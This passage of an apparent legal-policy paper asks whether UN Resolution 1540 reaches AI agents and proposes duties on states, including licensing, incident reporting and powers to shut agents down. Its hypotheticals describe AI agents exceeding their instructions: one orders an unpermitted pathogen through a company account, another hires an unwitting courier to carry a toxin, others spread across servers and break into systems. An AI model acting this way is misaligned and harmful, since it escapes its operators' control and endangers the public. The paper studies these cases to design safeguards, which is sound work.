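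The resolution's purpose does not settle the matter. The Council was imposing duties on states that had not negotiated them, and some of those states objected at the time, which is a reason not to stretch the words far beyond what governments thought they were accepting. Later practice also favours the narrow reading. At the Council's early 2026 briefing on Islamic State, summarised in the United Nations' *Terrorists’ Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability* (2026), speakers discussed AI as a tool that terrorists use, alongside drones and cryptocurrency. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) expected the same emphasis at the Council's meeting on the 25th anniversary of the 11 September attacks. Just Security separates "an agent malfunction" from "misuse by a state or non-state actor", which makes sense only if the malfunctioning agent is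 not itself a non-State actor.

A wide reading would also be hard to apply. A government told to prohibit "the agent" from possessing anthrax would have to decide whether that meant the model, one running copy or a group of copies working together. *How to Count AIs* treats dividing AI systems into separate, lasting units as an unsolved legal problem. It proposes to solve it with an "Algorithmic Corporation", owned by humans and run by AI systems, that could hold property and go to court in its own name. Such a corporation would clearly be an entity, as an ordinary company already is, even if an AI agent makes most of its decisions.

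The narrow reading therefore seems better, though the wide one is not absurd. The choice matters most for paragraph 1, which forbids states to support non-State actors that seek these weapons. On the narrow reading, a government that knowingly provided servers to an agent trying to make a biological weapon would not break paragraph 1 unless a person or organisation was also involved. This is less of a problem in older treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to transfer such weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", and the Non-Proliferation Treaty uses the same phrase for nuclear weapons, which covers a machine however it is classified.

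### "Lawful authority"

An AI agent that nobody supervises would easily meet the condition that a non-State actor not be acting under a state's lawful authority, since no state has authorised what it is doing. The condition matters more for people and agents with some official connection. Whether they count as non-State actors depends on the activity, not on their job. A scientist in a government laboratory who secretly sells a sample is a non-State actor for that sale.

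This differs from the rules on attribution, under which a state is responsible for the acts of officials who exceed their authority. The scientist's sale could be both an act of the state under those rules, if he made it in his official capacity, and the act of a non-State actor under Resolution 1540. If a government's AI agent went beyond its instructions and sought a weapon, there would be no non-State actor under the narrow reading, because the agent is not an entity and the officials who ran it were doing their jobs. The government would have to answer under the weapons treaties and the ordinary law of state responsibility.

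Private companies can also have lawful authority for some activities. A vaccine maker with a permit to keep a dangerous bacterium presumably has that authority while it stays within the permit. If its AI agent ordered a different pathogen, the permit would not cover the order, and the company would be a non-State actor for that order.

### Machines as means of delivery

The resolution's definition of means of delivery covers missiles, rockets and "other unmanned systems". One could infer that the Council considered machines and treated them as things non-State actors must not have, which would mean that machines cannot be non-State actors themselves.

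That inference is fair but weak. In 2004 the Council was thinking of missiles and drones, and it had no reason to consider a machine that might seek a weapon itself. The drafters were classifying vehicles, so the definition does not settle how they would have classified a program that can place orders and hire people.

The resolution's definition of "means of delivery" also covers very little AI. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argues that an AI system can be a means of delivery if it is autonomous and its designers built it to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, replies that AI only improves delivery systems and is not one itself. Punzi seems right about software built into a drone designed to spread a nerve agent, since the drone would not work as a system without it. Nicolini is right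 about a general-purpose agent on a rented server, which nobody designed for that use. Nearly all the agents that companies now sell are general-purpose.

### Prohibitions and controls

The difference between the prohibitions of paragraph 2 and the controls of paragraph 3 matters more for AI agents than the meaning of "entity".

States mostly carry out paragraph 2 through criminal law, and *Security Council Resolution 1540*, a page by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes the paragraph as requiring them to criminalise the listed acts. Criminal law works by threatening people, charging them and proving what they intended. Software does not fear prison and cannot be a defendant, and Krook adds that the law does not regard it as capable of acting or of having a guilty mind. An agent trained to obey the criminal law may well do so, but then the person who needs the incentive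 is its developer, who already counts as an individual or entity.

Intent also affects whether something is a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless someone intends them for a permitted purpose, and the Biological Weapons Convention exempts germs and toxins held in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification. Resolution 1540 does not define the weapons, so the treaties are the natural guide. If the law does not attribute intentions to an agent, it is hard to say that the agent wanted a chemical for use as a weapon, even if the agent counts as an entity.

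Paragraph 2 does not require offences to depend on intent, or even penalties to be criminal. A government could make a company liable for failing to take reasonable precautions against its agent seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The company would be the non-State actor, so nobody would need to reinterpret the definition. As evidence accumulates that agents act outside their instructions, a law that punishes only deliberate acquisition will become harder to describe as "effective", as paragraph 2 requires.

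Paragraph 3 does not mention non-State actors, and its controls work regardless of who seeks access. A guard protects a freezer of pathogens against anyone without permission, and an official can refuse a permit without deciding whether the applicant is a person, a company or a program. As in *Corfu Channel*, the state's duty does not depend on identifying a culprit. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) describes the resolution's aim as preventing proliferation "especially by non-state actors", which implies that others are covered too.

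The controls apply only to items that are already listed or covered by a treaty, and they work best on physical things. An agent that produced a weapon design from unlisted information might never meet a guard, a customs officer or a licensing official. The controls also depend on identity checks. Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that licensing authorities consider the item, its destination, its stated use and the end user, and argues that AI makes the end user the most important of the four. An agent using a real company's account would be hard to detect by checking that the company exists.

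### A person with an agent

Suppose someone wants a chemical weapon and tells an AI agent to find the ingredients and arrange the purchase. The user is an individual acting without any state's authority, and the agent is his instrument, as a telephone would be. The laws that paragraph 2 requires would cover the attempt as well as the acquisition. If he used a false name, the authorities might never find him, but that is a problem of enforcement rather than a gap in the resolution.

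The user's liability is harder to establish when the agent does more than he asked. For example, a user might order an agent to extort money from a food company, and the agent might try to buy a toxin to make the threat convincing. Krook, relying on an English rule about accomplices, suggests that a user would be liable for a larger crime of the same kind if he foresaw it as possible. But the UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence of intent. An English court might therefore convict the user of blackmail but acquit him of trying to acquire the toxin.

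The agent's developer would probably not have committed an offence. Paragraph 2 requires states to prohibit assisting in the listed acts, but it lets them decide what someone must have known to be guilty of assisting. A developer whose safeguards the user had deliberately bypassed could argue that it had tried to prevent such use.

### An agent that acts unasked

A drug company asks an AI agent to speed up its vaccine research. The agent decides it needs a dangerous pathogen, which the company has no permit to hold, and orders a sample through the company's purchasing account. Nobody at the company asked for the sample or knows about the order.

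Paragraph 2 is of little use here because the company did not intend to acquire the pathogen, and the sample may not count as a weapon if its purpose was vaccine research. Suppose instead that a fault led the agent to pursue something that would look like a weapon if a person were making it. Krook concludes that, under traditional rules, the user, the agent and the developer would all escape criminal liability for a crime the agent commits on its own initiative. The state would probably not have broken paragraph 2 either, because it had the required law and no one violated it. The position changes if an employee finds the sample and the company decides to keep it, because the company then knowingly possesses it.

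Paragraph 3 works much better. The supplier should ask for a permit and refuse the order if the company cannot produce one. If the country has no permit system, it was in breach of the resolution before the agent placed the order. If it has one and the supplier ignored it, the government should penalise the supplier.

The controls could fail if the company did have a permit for that pathogen, because the order would then look genuine. To address this, a regulator could require a named scientist to approve each order personally, outside any system the agent can reach. Paragraph 3 does not spell out such a rule, but it requires effective measures and end-user controls, and a human signature seems an easy way to provide them. It would also help against dishonest employees.

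### An agent that hires an unwitting person

AI agents can already pay people to do physical errands. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where agents advertise jobs for humans, and quotes a February 2026 listing seeking someone to bring a cold Pepsi to the agent's user in Barcelona. Suppose that an agent with no identifiable operator hires a courier to collect a sealed package from a laboratory. The package contains a controlled toxin, but the courier thinks it contains ordinary supplies.

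Under an old rule of English law, a person who uses someone innocent to commit a crime is guilty of it. In *Saunders and Archer*, a sixteenth-century case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she innocently passed it to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder, but the wife was not. By the same rule, a person who used an AI agent to hire the unwitting courier would be guilty as if he had carried the toxin himself. But the rule requires a guilty person somewhere in the chain, and there is none if the agent acted on its own.

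The courier is the one clear non-State actor here. He is an individual who transported the toxin without any state's authority. The definition does not require him to know what he was doing. The state must therefore have a law that forbids such transport, although the law may excuse someone who could not have known. If he suspected the truth and avoided asking, courts may treat his wilful ignorance as knowledge.

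Krook would make people hired by AI agents strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. That seems too harsh for a courier who is not allowed to open the package, and punishing him would do little to deter the agent. It would be fairer and more effective to put the duty on the laboratory, which knows what is in the package and can release it only to an approved carrier. Paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 already requires controls on such items in transport.

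### The dual-use objection

Punzi argues that dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, "seem to be excluded" from Resolution 1540 because its provisions concern applications specifically intended to spread nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. She calls this an important gap.

Resolution 1540 requires special design only in its definition of means of delivery. Listed items count as related materials if they "could be used" to make or use the weapons, so the test is what an item can do, whatever its maker intended. Many control lists include ordinary industrial equipment and chemicals for this reason. The preamble also warns against using peaceful goals as a cover for proliferation, which would be pointless if the resolution ignored dual-use goods.

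Nicolini similarly claims that "related materials" have always meant things such as precursors, toxins and specialised equipment, and so cannot include AI. But the definition also includes "technology". Kim notes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, controls information required to develop, produce or use the items on its lists. Software that detects faults in equipment for producing controlled materials can be subject to control even though the same technique has civilian uses.

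A narrower version of the objection is stronger. AI is not generally a listed item in its own right, so a general-purpose model falls outside "related materials" unless it fits the description of something on a list. Governments could list some models, but Kim shows why that is difficult. In 2020 the United States introduced controls on certain software for analysing geographical images and described the software partly by its use of a particular kind of neural network. Companies, including ride-hailing firms, objected that the description fitted a widely used technique.

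A model's stated purpose is also a poor guide, because a buyer can retrain it. Kim cites a surveillance model trained on daylight pictures that researchers adapted for use at night with only a set of infrared images. He worries that if governments respond by judging buyers instead of products, they will start refusing countries they distrust, and a resolution about non-State actors will become a tool of rivalry between states. This danger is real for controls on the sale of AI models, but smaller for checks on who may buy a pathogen, which the hypothetical cases above depend on.

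### Weapons of mass destruction only

Resolution 1540 covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It does not apply to an AI agent that shuts down a hospital's network, empties a bank's accounts or copies a health ministry's records, regardless of who runs the agent or how "entity" is defined. The 2026 intrusions, including the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, are also outside its scope. A leak at a chemical plant caused by an agent would be a borderline case, but the plant's chemicals would probably not count as a weapon if the leak was an accident with no hostile purpose.

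Punzi suggests that generative AI could itself become a weapon of mass destruction, for example by spreading disinformation that destabilises a country. Even if that were a fair use of the phrase, it would not bring AI within the resolution. As Datan points out, the text does not use "weapons of mass destruction" in any operational sense, and the duties refer to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Stretching the phrase to cover disinformation would also weaken the strongest reason for having such a resolution, which is that these weapons can kill very large numbers of people.

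Punzi's other concern, that AI may make the traditional weapons easier to produce, has become more serious. She cited OpenAI's late-2023 framework, which rated this risk as low. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The resolution already requires states to prohibit people from making these weapons with AI's help, but it does not expressly require them to regulate the models that provide that help.

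Nicolini sets aside the use of AI to enhance nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the topic closest to Resolution 1540, and treats AI-enabled weapons as a separate danger. Her main example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that a UN panel said in 2021 might have attacked people in Libya without human control. She is right that the incident fell outside the resolution, since the drone carried conventional explosives. Her claim that militias used it is doubtful, because the panel described an operation by forces of the UN-recognised government. If so, the Kargu-2 is a poor example of a weapon reaching non-State actors.

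Punzi wants the resolution to explicitly cover AI's influence on the development and spread of these weapons, with guidelines for implementing the new provisions. Nicolini goes further, suggesting that the Council could either amend the definitions to include AI, autonomous systems and AI-enabled cyber tools and require national laws on them, or adopt a separate resolution on emerging technologies. She thinks amending the definitions would avoid some of the political difficulty of negotiating a new text, but this advantage is small because the Council can amend a resolution only by adopting another, which is open to the same veto.

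Amending the definition of a non-State actor would do little about the agents themselves, because there would still be no one to punish under paragraph 2. A short technical guide on paragraph 3 would do more. It could explain how suppliers should confirm that an authorised person approved an order, and how laboratories should check a carrier hired online. The 1540 Committee can issue voluntary guides without a new resolution, and Punzi notes that later resolutions in the series already express concern about the use of rapid scientific advances for proliferation. A guide framed as advice on export and laboratory controls might also avoid Russia's objection to bringing information security into the Committee's work, since it would tell suppliers whom to check without regulating AI.

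## A Security Council resolution on AI modelled on 1540

Resolution 1540 covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so the Security Council would need a new resolution to require every state to control AI agents in general. The Council has the same Chapter VII powers as in 2004, but much of what made Resolution 1540 workable is missing or weaker for AI.

### What would carry over from 1540

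A customs officer enforcing Resolution 1540 can look up a pump or a chemical on a control list. Groups of exporting countries had spent decades compiling such lists before the Security Council adopted the resolution, and other governments could copy them. Nobody has a list of dangerous AI agents, and one would be hard to write because the danger depends on the tools and permissions an operator gives the agent as well as on the model. The same model may be harmless with access to a calendar but dangerous with access to a company's passwords.

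Legislators have mostly fallen back on the amount of computing used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. These thresholds are fairly easy to check, but they go out of date as developers learn to do more with less computing. The Council could let a technical body set and revise the number. It did something similar for money laundering in Resolution 1617 (2005), which strongly urged states to follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that updates them. A list of large developers and data centres would last longer than a list of agents, since companies and buildings change more slowly than software.

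Governments may disagree about definitions mainly because of their interests rather than a lack of clarity. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that they still dispute whether a weapon must identify its target, as well as select and attack it, to fall within the talks. It traces the dispute to each government's interest in a broad or a narrow instrument. A government with large AI companies would likewise have an interest in a narrow definition of "AI agent".

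The lack of existing treaties is a bigger problem than the lack of lists. By 2004 most states had already renounced biological and chemical weapons, so the Security Council only had to extend an accepted ban to private people and the few states outside the treaties. The Council of Europe's AI convention is apparently not yet in force and leaves governments free to choose how firmly they regulate companies. A resolution on AI would therefore have to create most of its rules as well as make them universal.

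The Council must also determine under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists. On 11 September 2026 its members unanimously called for an effective system to counter terrorists' use of new technologies, including AI, according to The Siasat Daily's *United Nations calls for adopting AI to counter terrorists* (2026), but they have not agreed that an AI agent acting without being asked is a threat. *Aware but Unwired*, a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that governments designed the Council to deal with identifiable actors and attributable conduct, and that few people have worked out what AI means for Article 39.

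Under the Charter, a threat to the peace does not need a human wrongdoer. In Resolution 2177 (2014) the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although nobody had caused it deliberately. That resolution did not require states to pass laws, so it is only a partial precedent. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal would surely not qualify as a threat to the peace, but agents that shut down hospitals in several countries at once might. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* gave the Council a more traditional reason to act, warning that algorithms reacting to one another could start a war.

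Resolution 1540 addresses states, and this feature transfers best to AI. States have police, courts and regulators, and they can give orders to the companies that develop models and own data centres. Only a few countries host frontier developers, but an agent can run wherever somebody rents out servers, so duties covering servers would need to be universal. Many small states would have to pass laws about an industry they barely have, as island states without laboratories did after 2004.

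### Five possible duties

The controls in paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 are a better model than paragraph 2, which fits poorly because it depends on prohibiting and punishing non-State actors. A new resolution could require "appropriate" and "effective" controls over developers and servers, and state that the controls apply whether or not any person directed the agent.

**Licensing or registration of large developers.** Each state would keep a register of companies on its territory that train models above the threshold. A register only identifies the developers, whereas a licensing system would let the government refuse permission or attach conditions. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for licensing when he briefed the Council in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).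 The duty should cover models that a company uses only internally, because the model behind the Medicare breach was used that way.

If an agent with no identifiable operator attacked a hospital, the government could use the register to identify developers and order them to search their records. The search would miss downloaded copies, so a licence could also forbid developers to publish models, but this would hurt defenders. Hugging Face told the Council that it had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

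The resolution should have states require providers of computing power to verify their customers' identities, as banks already must. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train large models. A worldwide version would make it harder for an AI agent to earn money and rent servers under a false name. If an agent did cause harm, investigators would at least have a name and a payment record to start from.

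Running an agent takes far less computing than training its model. A computing threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers from identity checks would miss many agents, and one low enough to catch them would make companies collect identity documents from millions of people. An agent could also pay someone to open an account. A reasonable compromise would be light checks for everyone, with stricter ones for large customers and for any account that has drawn a credible complaint.

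Companies would **report serious incidents** to their government within a fixed time, and the government would warn any state at risk. Bengio asked the Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for rapid reporting and for secure channels through which governments and companies could share information about new threats. *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports both requests. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted stronger disclosure standards, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Because a leading critic and the head of the company that caused the incidents want much the same thing, this duty should be easier to agree on than most.

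To cover agents with no identifiable operator, the definition of a reportable incident would have to be based on its effects. A hospital, for example, should report that an AI agent appears to have entered its systems, even if it cannot say whose agent it was. Reports from several victims could then show that one agent, or several copies of it, had caused what looked like separate break-ins.

To be able to stop an agent, a state would need a law allowing an official to order a developer to cut off a model, or a data centre to disconnect machines and preserve their records. It would also need someone on duty at all hours. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime already requires its parties to have a contact point available around the clock.

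The duty to shut down servers is the most useful of the five against an untraceable agent, because authorities can unplug a server without identifying its operator. It would work badly if the agent had spread to private machines in many countries, because governments would have to act together and quickly.

The power to stop an AI agent is also the easiest to abuse. Resolution 1373 (2001) obliged all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism but did not define terrorism, and critics warned that governments could use the resolution against their opponents. A government could similarly call a dissident's website a rogue agent. A new resolution should limit the power to cases of serious harm and require prompt review by a court.

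Governments would help other states by answering their requests, preserving logs and lending experts to countries without their own. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) explains that the evidence of a computer intrusion is often spread across several countries, and that tracing the intrusion to a device may still not reveal who was behind it. Tracing an AI agent that moves between servers in different countries would require help from each of those countries.

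Existing law does not guarantee that states will help one another after an AI agent causes serious harm. Many legal assistance treaties let a government refuse if the conduct would not be a crime under its own law, and an agent's unintended act may not be a crime anywhere. A resolution could require assistance after serious harm even if no one had committed an offence.

### May the Council legislate for the world?

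At the Council's open debate in April 2004, India's ambassador warned that legislating through Chapter VII could disrupt the Charter's balance between the Council and the General Assembly. India also refused to accept obligations from treaties it had not joined. Pakistan, then a Council member, similarly objected that the Council could not legislate for the world, but it voted for Resolution 1540.

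The Charter gives this objection some support. Under Article 26 the Council draws up plans for regulating armaments but must submit them to the members, which suggests that the members decide. Article 13 gives the General Assembly the task of encouraging the development of international law. Writing about Resolution 1373 in 2003, the legal scholar Matthew Happold argued that Chapter VII allows the Council to respond to particular situations but not to impose general duties with no end date. Representation is also a problem, since fifteen governments decide for 193 and five of them can exempt themselves by veto.

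Stefan Talmon replied in the *American Journal of International Law* in 2005 that the Council may legislate within limits. Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace", which can be a general danger as well as a particular war. Talmon's limits include necessity and proportionality, and he thought Council legislation should reflect the general will of the UN's members. The Yugoslavia tribunal's 1995 decision in *Tadić* partly supports both sides. The tribunal accepted that the Council could take measures that Article 41 does not mention, such as creating a criminal court, but it also observed that the UN system has no legislature in the technical sense.

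State practice since 2004 supports the Council's power to require all states to legislate. Nearly all states, including India, have submitted reports under Resolution 1540. In Resolution 2178 (2014), the Council again required every state to pass criminal laws, this time about people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups. States that comply may still object to the Council imposing laws this way, but few now treat these resolutions as void.

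The objection is stronger for AI than it was for weapons. In 2004 the Council could fairly claim that nearly every government already opposed the private possession of nerve agents, whereas governments disagree about whether to regulate AI at all. India is still wary. Its ambassador told the Council on 24 November 2026 that states must address the misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-State actors, but he also complained in a post that countries use export controls and licensing regimes to deny technology to others (ETV Bharat, *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts*, 2026). India would probably see a duty to license developers as another such regime.

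The Council probably has the power to adopt a narrow resolution about agents that could cause grave harm across borders, but it would have a weak case for regulating the AI industry in general. Drafters could answer part of Happold's objection by giving the resolution an end date, perhaps five years away, so that it lapsed unless the Council renewed it. Any permanent member could then end it by vetoing the renewal, whereas any permanent member can keep Resolution 1540 in force by vetoing its repeal.

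### What the Council has done so far

The Council has discussed AI often and agreed on very little. The main steps up to the end of November 2026 were these.

| Date | Step | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | First meeting on AI, chaired by Britain | None |
| December 2024 | Ministerial briefing chaired by the United States | None |
| September 2025 | Open debate convened by South Korea | None |
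| 31 December 2025 | Joint statement by Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece | Four members only |
| 2 September 2026 | Informal dialogue on using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts | None reported |
| 11 September 2026 | Meeting on terrorism | Unanimous, on terrorists' use of AI |
| 23 September 2026 | Briefing on frontier AI risk | None reported |
| 18 November 2026 | First meeting of an informal expert group on technology | Not applicable |
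| 24 November 2026 | Open debate on technology and conflict | None reported |

The four-member statement committed its signatories only to keep AI's implications under review. According to the Stimson Center, its wording reflects a division among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. Security Council Report recommended an expert group in March, and one has since held its first meeting, according to Global Issues. The group is informal, so it can brief members but cannot oversee national laws as the 1540 Committee does. *Aware but Unwired* finds that the permanent members lack the consensus to create a formal body.

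The September briefing was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France convened it and argued that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical attacks more accessible. This cautious argument would bring AI within the Council's remit through weapons it already regulates, but it leaves out AI agents that cause harm no one intended.

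Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council that misuse and loss of control of AI could endanger humanity as a whole. He suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, together with common standards for testing models. The testing standards would add more than the ban. Resolution 1540 already requires states to prohibit non-state actors from making biological weapons by any method, so the ban would add little unless it also required developers to build in safeguards.

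### The veto

A resolution on AI needs nine votes and no veto. A permanent member that does not support the resolution can still let it pass by abstaining, which does not count as a veto. Britain and France would be the most likely sponsors. In the *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, the British minister told the Council that governments "cannot outsource to private companies" their duty to protect people, and called for rigorous testing of frontier models. He also spoke of agreeing a single set of global principles and standards, but did not ask for a binding resolution.

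The United States is the main obstacle to such a resolution. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that his government "totally" rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports. A year later, after the summer's incidents, he took much the same position. He warned that dialogue in the Council must not drift towards global governance, and proposed that governments share good practice for use at home, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Resolution 1540, by contrast, began as an American idea. President Bush put it to the General Assembly in September 2003, and it is hard to imagine the resolution being adopted without American pressure on the doubters.

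China is more favourable to the UN but warier of controls. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council in September that large technology companies should accept legal regulation. In November, according to the Egyptian site El Balad, he called the UN the main channel for governing technology worldwide, but warned against stretching the idea of national security and putting up technological barriers. China would probably accept a duty to report incidents more readily than a licensing rule that might let Washington keep technology from Chinese companies.

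According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting, Russia's deputy ambassador said in September that states should decide on human control over AI at the national level, and that any dialogue should be inclusive and rest on consensus. Russia has been more active in the General Assembly, where it drafted a resolution calling for broader access to AI for developing countries. A committee approved it in November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The vote suggests that many governments worry about being denied AI, which could make them wary of new controls.

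Incident reporting seems the most likely subject for agreement. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that before President Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the two governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. They announced an incident channel after the meeting. Two governments that accept a duty to warn each other might let the Council ask other states to join. However, they may prefer a private channel because it lets them decide what the rest of the world learns.

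A catastrophe could change these positions quickly. The Council adopted Resolution 1373 only 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A resolution on AI written in similar haste might be too broad, or aimed only at whatever had just gone wrong. Governments would therefore benefit from agreeing on a draft beforehand, even if nobody would vote for it today.

### A treaty instead

A treaty avoids the objection to Council legislation because states choose whether to join. It can also set out detailed rules and provide for inspectors, which no permanent member would accept from the Council without a long negotiation. Its main drawback is that the states whose participation matters most may not join, a problem that was one of the reasons for adopting Resolution 1540.

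In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a far-reaching draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a facility that inspectors could monitor. Because the parties would not trust one another, the inspectors would track chips and check how people used them.

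The draft is about preventing superintelligence, so it deals with harm from present agents only indirectly. Monitoring large clusters would show investigators many of the places where a powerful agent could run. But 16 such chips can run quite capable models, so an agent could operate on a smaller, unmonitored cluster. The draft has no real equivalent of the duties to warn other states and help them after an intrusion. It would also require far more of governments than the five duties do, because it would halt the training of new frontier models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

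More modest negotiations have also failed. In November 2026, after years of talks in Geneva, around 100 countries tried and failed to start negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Global Issues. The group leading those talks works by consensus, so a few governments can block the rest, much as with a Security Council veto. *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risk within a year, with independent oversight. A year seems too short to agree on anything binding.

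The response to Chernobyl is a more encouraging precedent. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days. By September governments had adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency, one requiring early notification of accidents that could affect other countries and the other arranging assistance. They agreed this quickly partly because neither convention restricted how a country ran its reactors. Similar treaties on AI incidents would cover two of the five duties, reporting and assistance, and require little of governments that oppose regulation.

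The two routes can also be combined. The Council took several of the duties in Resolution 1373 from a 1999 convention on the financing of terrorism that had not yet come into force. If the countries with the most developers and data centres agreed on a short treaty about reporting incidents, stopping agents and helping one another, the Council could later extend those duties to states that had not joined. India could still object to the method, but the most affected states would already have accepted the rules, as they largely had in 2004.
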